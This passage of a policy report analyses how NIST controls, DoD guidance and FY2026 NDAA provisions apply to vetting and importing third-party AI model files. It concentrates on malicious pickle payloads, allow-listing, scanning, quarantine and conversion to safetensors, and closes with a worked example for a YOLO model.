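CM-7(5) covers "software programs authorized to execute on the system". Someone who considers models to be data can argue that the operating system executes Python rather than the model file, which Python opens as it would a spreadsheet. A safetensors file contains only numbers and labels, which people wouldn't normally call a program. If every file that affects a program's behavior needed approval, the list would be too long to maintain.

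NIST's discussion also mentions scripts, which weakens this argument. The processor doesn't execute a Python script directly either. An approved interpreter reads it and follows its instructions, as happens with a pickle. Sedgewick and colleagues even include configuration files among the components that a list can authorize, and a pickle that can call functions is closer to a program than a configuration file is.

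MITRE's guide supports the broader view. Kressel and colleagues define an AI model as "a software program and its algorithms", put training data in a separate category, and list CM-7 for models under threats such as configuration errors and loss of the model. But these entries mainly concern protecting a model from attackers. The guide does not list CM-7 for models that arrive through a compromised supply chain, where an allow-list would help most. Its definition also fits a complete, running model better than a file of weights.

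The draft overlay for AI systems doesn't settle whether software allow-listing covers model files. NIST does not mention CM-7(5), CM-8 or CM-11 in the January outline, but it states that the outline's list of controls is incomplete.

A pickle file is best read as both data and software, because it contains arrays as well as instructions that an approved interpreter runs. Repository code is clearly software. Safetensors weights are data, so CM-7(5) doesn't require approval for them, although an agency may want it anyway. GGUF files are harder to classify because their weights are data but their chat templates can contain logic. An agency could approve the template separately, as it would a script.

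Treating pickle files as software requires more than most agencies will expect, because approving a copy of Python doesn't approve every pickle file, just as it doesn't approve every script. An agency that disagrees with this reading should at least say so in its security plan.

### Downloads by users, and code without a warranty

CM-11 requires an organization to set and enforce rules for user-installed software and to monitor compliance. NIST gives downloads from an approved app store as an example of what to permit, and software of "unknown or suspect pedigrees" as an example of what to prohibit. Many models on a public hub would belong in the prohibited group.

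It is unclear whether downloading a model counts as "installing" software. Loading a model from Hugging Face usually takes one line of Python, which saves the files in the user's own folder without an installer or administrator rights. The enhancement CM-11(2), which reserves installation for privileged users, would therefore have little effect unless the organization also blocked downloads from the hub. A policy that explicitly names model downloads avoids this ambiguity. CM-11(3) adds automatic enforcement, which matters because a data scientist may not realize that a library has downloaded a model in the background.

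Three enhancements of CM-7 deal with code that an organization doesn't fully trust:

- CM-7(6) requires the user-installed software that the organization names to run in a confined environment with limited privileges.
- CM-7(7) allows binary or machine-executable code to run only in a confined environment and with explicit approval, if it comes without source code or from a source that offers little or no warranty.
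- CM-7(8) prohibits such code altogether, except for compelling needs that the authorizing official approves.

CM-7(6) is the easiest to apply to models because the organization writes its own list of software to confine. The list could include all models from public hubs, whatever their format. Confinement would limit a payload's access to passwords and other machines, even if no scanner had recognized the payload.

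The other two depend on whether a pickle counts as "binary or machine-executable code". Its instructions run on a virtual machine rather than directly on the processor, so a literal reading could exclude it. If pickles do count, CM-7(8) would ban most pickle models from public hubs unless the authorizing official made an exception. The control would also affect much of the software used with them, since NIST applies it to open-source software and notes that such software has no warranty. An agency that chose CM-7(8) only to keep out malicious pickles might also need an exception for PyTorch.

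### Models in the inventory

CM-8 requires an accurate inventory of a system's components, including software. NIST lists version numbers, owners, suppliers and licenses as examples of useful information to include. The organization chooses the level of detail, so an inventory could list a server's copy of Python but leave out the model files stored on that server.

If the agency treats models as data, it may record them only under CM-12, which covers where information is and who has access to it. That record would help someone find a model but might not show who published it or which version it is. Changes to the model could also escape review, because under CM-3 an organization reviews changes to the configuration items it has defined. CM-4(1) calls for testing changes in a separate environment and looking for "intentional malice", among other things. Both controls are much more useful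 if the model is one of the defined configuration items.

It is simpler to inventory every model and record its format. A useful entry would include the repository, the exact version, a hash of each file, and whether the model requires custom code. CM-8(3) can then help because it calls for automatic detection of unauthorized components and lets the organization isolate them or cut off their network access.

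An inventory that includes model hashes would help an agency find its copies of a malicious model after an incident. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest taking hashes of malicious files from one machine and using allow-listing tools to search others for them. The agency could compare its hashes with those in a published report in minutes, including hashes of models it had renamed or copied to an internal registry.

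### What an approved hash proves

A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one somebody approved, but the approval may have been a mistake. Sedgewick and colleagues call a hash reliable only if it "is already known to be associated with a good file". Suppose a reviewer checks a malicious pickle with an antivirus program that can't read the pickle format, sees no warning and approves the hash. Every machine that uses the list will accept the file, and the matching hash will make it look safer than an unknown model.

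Shortcuts in building the list can cause the same problem on a larger scale. One common method is to scan an existing machine and approve everything on it. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend this only for a clean machine that no user has touched, since otherwise the list may include malware. An agency that added the hashes of all the models already on its research servers to the list would approve any malicious ones among them.

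Many products also let administrators name a "trusted updater", a program whose files the product approves automatically. This is sensible for a tool that installs security patches. But if an administrator gave the same status to a tool that downloads models from Hugging Face, the allow-list would approve any file the tool downloaded, no matter who uploaded it.

Even a sound review covers only the files the reviewer saw. With a flaw like CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers, every file in the approved model could match its hash while the malicious code came from another repository. An allow-list that also covers scripts might block that code.

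CM-14 requires an organization to verify the digital signatures of chosen components before installation. This can show who published a model and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. But a malicious publisher can also sign a file, so the organization still has to decide which publishers it trusts.

The approval is more useful if the reviewer records what it was based on, such as the scanner and its version, the files it could read, and whether anyone read the repository code and the chat template. When a scanner adds support for another format, the agency can then find the models it needs to review again. If a model turns out to be malicious, someone has to remove its hash from the list, or it will still be approved for the next person who downloads it.

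## What federal programs require before third-party weights are imported

A defense program must assess a third-party model before using it, and an authorizing official must accept the risk of the system that will run it. The main binding rules don't specify a file format or require a scanner that can read pickle. Official advice covers both, but programs don't have to follow it. Programs have some choice over which security controls to adopt, but they must follow the ones they adopt.

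The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War (DoW), has written a guide for AI systems. Civilian agencies have NIST's general catalog and an unfinished AI overlay. The defense guide doesn't bind them, but they can use parts of it.

### Assessing the model and authorizing the system

Under DoD Instruction 8510.01, every system needs a valid authorization before it starts operating, including systems that contractors run on the department's behalf. DoD's tailoring guide for AI systems applies this rule by splitting an AI system into the model and an infrastructure layer, which is the servers, storage and network that the model runs on, plus their security tools. The infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate. The model doesn't need its own, but it has to go through a shorter process called Assess Only, and the program adds the results to the system's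 authorization package.

The package should show where the program got the model, how its makers trained it, and the results of scans and cybersecurity tests. For a model from a public hub, the program may have only the publisher's own description of its origin and training. A program that copied the fake Privacy Filter's page into its package would have recorded a false origin.

DoD also recommends a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. Safetensors weights contain no software components, but the libraries that load them do, and a reviewer can use the list to find any that are out of date.

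Adding a model to a system that is already authorized typically doesn't require a new authorization. The authorizing official has the final say, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new authorization. DoD gives no examples of such a change. The first pickle file on a server that had only loaded safetensors files would be a good candidate, though an official who thinks of all models as data might see no change in risk.

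DoD also acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to what evidence is sufficient for the assessment, and wants teams to work out with the authorizing official what each stage must verify. In 2024 David McKeown, DoD's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that the department's AI security overlay, apparently the first version of this guide, was "a little bit more vague" than usual. Version 2, from July 2025, added lists of controls for assessing models.

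If a scan of the infrastructure or an application finds a serious problem that the team can't fix, the authorizing official can refuse the authorization or justify the risk in writing. A program that handled every model scanner alarm this way would soon be refusing or writing justifications for many harmless YOLO models, so it needs someone who can read the file's instructions and explain what triggered the alarm.

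The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation. DoD wants organizations to use it when they update a system and during annual reviews, but a pickle file that a team downloaded in 2023 could easily still be in use without having been assessed under the guide.

### A binding rule for third-party software

DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is more specific about outside suppliers. The instruction took effect on September 8, 2026, and military departments and defense agencies must request an exception to depart from it. All software on the department's networks needs machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build process and its security. The instruction also requires a bill of materials that includes third-party components and their dependencies. The tailoring guide cites a 2022 White House budget office memo for its bill of materials,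 but defense programs no longer depend on that memo because the new instruction requires a bill of materials directly.

Anyone choosing third-party software for the department has to address six risk factors. DoW wrote them for software in general, but they translate easily into questions about a model on a public hub:

| Risk factor | Question about a model |
|---|---|
| Sustainment | Does anyone still maintain the model and the library that loads it? |
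| Source trustworthiness | Who controls the account, and is this the original repository or a copy? |
| Dependencies | Which libraries does the model need, and does it come with its own code? |
| Security posture | Does the publisher fix problems that people report? |
| Integrity protections | Has the publisher signed the files, or listed their hashes somewhere else? |
| Foreign influence | Who owns, funds or controls the publisher? |

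Checking who controls the publishing account would have helped against several attacks in 2026. The fake Privacy Filter and the cryptomining campaign's copies of Qwen2 came from accounts unconnected to OpenAI or Alibaba, which a reviewer could have noticed without a scanner. The check is less useful if an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account.

Open-source software needs a further review. DoW distinguishes projects managed by an established foundation from those controlled by individuals or "small, unaudited groups", and requires checking how carefully the project reviews changes. PyTorch should do well in this review, but a model recently uploaded by one person would not.

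It is less clear whether the instruction covers weights. DoW defines covered software as any software, including firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services, but doesn't mention models in the definition, or weights or file formats in the procedures. Repository code is obviously software, and a pickle arguably is too, for the same reasons that it belongs under an allow-list. But developers who use AI to generate or test software must keep a record of the models, and DoW calls this record "analogous to the SBOM" (software bill of materials). That wording suggests that DoW doesn't regard a model as an ordinary software component.

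A program that treats a downloaded pickle as software will have trouble producing evidence of how it was built, because only the publisher knows. Converting the file to safetensors helps a little, because the program can document its own conversion, starting from the hash of the original, but not anything that happened earlier.

The instruction exempts software that the department develops with research money, from basic research through prototypes, until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. The exemption covers many of the teams most likely to try new models frequently. Their systems still need an authorization under Instruction 8510.01, but they don't have to apply the six risk factors. If a research team's model later goes into an operational system, the new owner should run the checks rather than assume they were already done.

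The tailoring guide is otherwise advisory, but the instruction allows AI tools to help write the department's proprietary software only if their developers have followed the guide's cybersecurity requirements and the department has explicitly authorized the tools. This requirement is awkward because the guide is mostly a list of controls from which programs select. A company seeking approval for its coding assistant can't tell from the guide alone which controls it has to meet, and the publisher of a free coding model on Hugging Face has probably never read the guide.

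### What Congress ordered

Congress has addressed malicious model files more directly than the department has. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity that addresses "model serialization attacks", supply chain attacks and tampering with models. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring, and provide for training staff to recognize weaknesses specific to AI.

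The order binds the Secretary of Defense, so individual programs have nothing to follow until the department issues the policy. The policy was due on June 16, 2026, 180 days after the act became law on December 18, 2025, but none appears to be public. In July 2026, the online library of the department's chief information officer (DoW CIO) listed the tailoring guide but no policy under section 1512. Some of the office's memos open only with a government identity card, so the department may have issued a policy that outsiders can't see.

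Congress also required a report by August 31, 2026, on how well the department protects its AI. The report had to cover software that staff use without authorization, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern. Covering unauthorized use makes sense because staff can easily download a model.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a second set of rules. The Secretary of Defense must develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires, then amend the defense procurement regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. The framework will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The definition of covered technology explicitly includes model weights, so they are covered whether or not they count as software.

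Section 1513 treats weights mainly as something to protect. The supply chain risks it lists are counterfeit parts and data poisoning, and it calls for security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. It doesn't mention code that runs when a model loads. A framework could meet all of these requirements by protecting the department's own models well, yet say little about the files the department imports. The section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update after 180 days.

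Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programs where feasible, and gave the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as an example. CMMC certifies that defense contractors meet security requirements. *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the department has suspended the program's second phase, which was due to begin in November 2026, after concerns about the burden on small contractors. The suspension leaves section 1513 in place but makes it less certain that the framework will reach contractors through CMMC.

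According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1532 of the same act prohibits Chinese and Russian AI systems and names DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A defense program should therefore find out who made a model before scanning the file. Many models on public hubs are modified versions of other companies' models, so this can mean tracing a model back through several publishers. The ban may also affect the choice of scanner, since DITTO uses a DeepSeek model by default, though a program could switch it to another company's model.

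U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team under the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to assess the department's AI models more generally. The team has until 2028 to assess major systems, so it is little help to a program importing a model now.

Programs are also under pressure to adopt models quickly. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a memo of January 9, 2026, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement. A House Armed Services Committee proposal for fiscal 2027 includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1513 itself directs the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

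Speed is a good argument for a rule on file formats. A federal program can check in seconds whether a file is valid safetensors, while clearing one suspicious pickle file can take an expert hours. A program that accepts pickle files will either fall behind on reviews or start ignoring alerts.

### What a cloud authorization covers

Many programs run models on a commercial cloud service that already has a FedRAMP authorization. The Department of Defense accepts that authorization for public information but requires the provider to meet additional defense controls for more sensitive information. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, issues provisional authorizations that a program's authorizing official can use as a basis for their own decision.

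These authorizations cover the provider's service, but the program must still assess any model it brings. DoD repeats this requirement for every arrangement it describes, whether the model runs on local hardware, in a cloud, on a small field device or in a weapon. If a program uploads a malicious pickle to an authorized cloud server, the provider's controls might limit the damage, but they don't make the pickle safe to load.

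The department's configuration rules, the STIGs, don't close this gap. In an example DoD gives, a tool that the Chief Digital and AI Officer uses to deploy models follows STIGs for application development, application services, proxy servers and the operating system. These are rules for ordinary software, and a server can comply with such rules and still load a pickle without restrictions.

### Choosing controls for a model

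The second half of the tailoring guide mostly lists controls by stage, with separate columns for the infrastructure and the model. A program must implement each control it selects for its security plan or get the authorizing official to accept the gap. The table shows where DoD marks the controls that matter most for malicious files as relevant to the model itself.

| Control | Design and acquisition | Development | Deployment and use |
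|---|---|---|---|
| SR-4 and SR-4(3), origin of a component and proof that it is genuine | Yes | – | – |
| SA-11(1), automated analysis of code | – | Yes | – |
| SI-7, integrity checks | – | Yes | – |
| CM-7(6) to CM-7(8), confining or banning code the program doesn't trust | – | Yes | – |
| CM-7(5), allow-listing | – | Yes | Yes |
| SC-18, mobile code | – | Yes | Yes |
| CM-8, inventory | – | Yes | Yes |
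| SI-3, malicious code protection | – | – | Yes |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | – | – | Yes |
| SC-44, detonation chambers | – | – | – |

The biggest problem is how late SI-3 appears in the lists. A data scientist usually first loads a downloaded model during development, to evaluate it, and a payload in the file would run then. A team that followed the lists stage by stage might not scan the file until it was ready for deployment, and by then the payload could have copied passwords from the development server.

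The lists only set priorities, so leaving SI-3 out of the development list doesn't exempt anyone from it. Development servers need their own authorization and should normally have SI-3 in their baseline. DoD also recommends scanning for vulnerabilities and insecure code whenever a team adds a model to a system. But a busy development team may well read only the list for its own stage and miss SI-3. Selecting SI-3 for models from the first download would prevent this.

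SI-7 has the opposite gap, because DoD marks integrity checks for models in development but not in deployment, where an attacker could replace an approved file. A program should keep checking the hash after the model goes into service.

The guide marks CM-7(5), the allow-listing control, twice in its model column, which gives some weak support to the broad view that allow-listing covers models. The support is weak because the same column contains controls on failed logins, personnel screening and emergency power switches, which make no sense for a file. A mark probably means that people working with a model should consider the control, so the marks don't establish that every weights file needs an entry on the allow-list.

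A program can't sensibly adopt every control and enhancement, because the model column for development alone has more than 150 and some of them conflict. For example, CM-7(7) permits code without a warranty in a confined environment, while CM-7(8) bans it with few exceptions. For third-party weights, the most valuable choices are probably SC-18 with a written rule that permits only data-based formats, CM-7(6) to confine any model that needs an exception, and SI-3 with a scanner that can read the permitted formats.

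DoD is firmer about scanners than about most other topics, saying that system owners and data scientists "need to use AI scanning tools" from a catalog that its research and engineering office maintains. They must use these tools alongside the ordinary scanners on the infrastructure, which is right because antivirus software did badly on malicious pickles in tests. However, the guide doesn't name the tools or the formats they can read, so a federal program should try them on a harmless test pickle before relying on them.

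Isolation gets less attention. DoD mentions cutting the training environment off from other networks to protect high-performance computers, but doesn't recommend a quarantine for new downloads. It does recommend a secure catalog where teams can find models for new missions. The department also encourages authorizing officials to reuse one another's evidence, which saves a lot of duplicate work but lets one poor review affect every program that relies on it.

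The guide also refers developers to NIST SP 800-218A, a publication on secure software development for generative AI, but only "as appropriate", so a program can choose whether to adopt its practices.

### Advice that names file formats

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agencies from seven other countries have given much more specific advice, last updated in March 2026, for any organization that develops or deploys AI, including government agencies. Each organization decides which measures to adopt.

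The agencies recommend weights-only loading and formats that can't execute code. They also advise checking hashes or digital signatures, choosing reputable publishers, and treating everything from the web as untrusted. Each organization should keep a registry of the exact model versions it has verified, tested and approved, and repeat those steps for every new version.

According to the agencies, safer formats and loading modes rarely have significant drawbacks. This is true for new language models, most of which already come as safetensors, but too optimistic for older and more unusual models, such as the YOLO files that fail to load in weights-only mode. A program that adopts the advice needs a procedure for those models, or its staff will switch the restriction off.

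The agencies are more cautious about model scanners. They suggest using them but warn that the tools' effectiveness is hard to verify and that organizations should judge it for themselves. The same scanners have produced very different results in different tests, which supports this warning.

Suggested ways to disrupt malware hidden in a model's weights include fine-tuning, compressing or pruning the model (removing some of its connections). Changing the weights can break the malware, but it often reduces performance somewhat. This seems excessive for most federal programs, since refusing any code that could extract the malware is easier and doesn't damage the model.

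The agencies recommend quarantining outside datasets on an isolated system until tests show a basic level of security. They don't explicitly recommend the same for models, where it makes at least as much sense. Their advice also covers malicious code in the components that accompany a model but doesn't mention chat templates, so a program has to add those to its own checklist.

### One model from download to approval

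Suppose a defense program wants to count vehicles in aerial photographs and finds a suitable YOLO model that a university group published on a public hub. The repository contains one pickle file, a settings file and a short Python script, but no safetensors version. The defense program plans to run the model on a server that already has an authorization.

In the table, "required" means a binding rule or the system's baseline mandates the step. "Selectable" steps become binding if the program puts the control in its security plan, and "advised" steps are optional.

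| Step | What the program does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Check the origin | Confirms on the university's own site that the account is genuine, and finds out who made the original model | Required if the model counts as software, and needed in any case to comply with the ban on Chinese and Russian AI |
| Quarantine | Downloads one exact version to an isolated machine without passwords, and records the hash of every file | Selectable, under CM-7(6) for the isolation and SI-7 for the hashes |
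| Scan for malware | Runs the normal antivirus program on all the files | Required by SI-3 |
| Scan the pickle | Runs a scanner that can read pickle instructions, and rejects any file it can't read | Advised |
| Review the code | Has someone read the Python script, with help from an analysis tool | Selectable, under SA-11(1) |
| Change the format | Gets or makes a safetensors version | Advised, or selectable through a format rule under SC-18 |
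| Test the model | Compares the old and new versions in quarantine, then tests the new one in a separate environment | Assessment required, separate environment selectable under CM-4(1) |
| Write up the evidence | Adds the source, training background, scans and test results to the authorization package | Required |
| Decide | The authorizing official accepts or rejects the risk | Required |
| Register the version | Adds the approved files to a registry and their hashes to the allow-list | Registry advised, allow-list selectable under CM-7(5) |

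A federal program that took only the required steps could scan the original pickle with antivirus software that can't read it, then load the file on its development server, where a new payload would probably run. The program could still describe the source and test results accurately and get its approval.

The pickle scanner is likely to flag the file, because YOLO models often use getattr. The reviewer finds that the file uses getattr only to fetch an ordinary part of the model, and records this with the scanner's name and version. If the scanner sends part of the file to an outside language model, that shouldn't be a problem, since the YOLO model is public. It would be different if the program had already trained the model on its own photographs, because DoW forbids putting nonpublic information into generative AI services unless they run on the department's own systems and have its approval.

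Weights-only loading will probably reject the file, so the program first asks the university group for a safetensors version. If the group doesn't reply, the program converts the pickle on the isolated machine. It runs both versions there on the same photographs to check whether the conversion changed the results, then copies out only the safetensors file. The model's structure now has to come from an installed YOLO library, which the program gets from its official source and adds to the bill of materials. The program no longer needs the repository's Python script and leaves it behind.

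The authorizing official receives a package with the hashes of both files, the explanation of the alarm, the record of the conversion and the test results. The server will use an already reviewed library to load a data-based file, so there is a good case that the server's risk hasn't changed and the existing authorization is enough. If the program had insisted on keeping the pickle, the official could have demanded a new authorization or a written plan to replace the file by a certain date.

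A civilian agency could follow the same steps. The defense instruction on software wouldn't apply to it, so its main requirements would be the SI-3 scan and the authorization. In both cases, the approval covers only one version of the model. If the university group publishes an improved version, that version also goes into quarantine.
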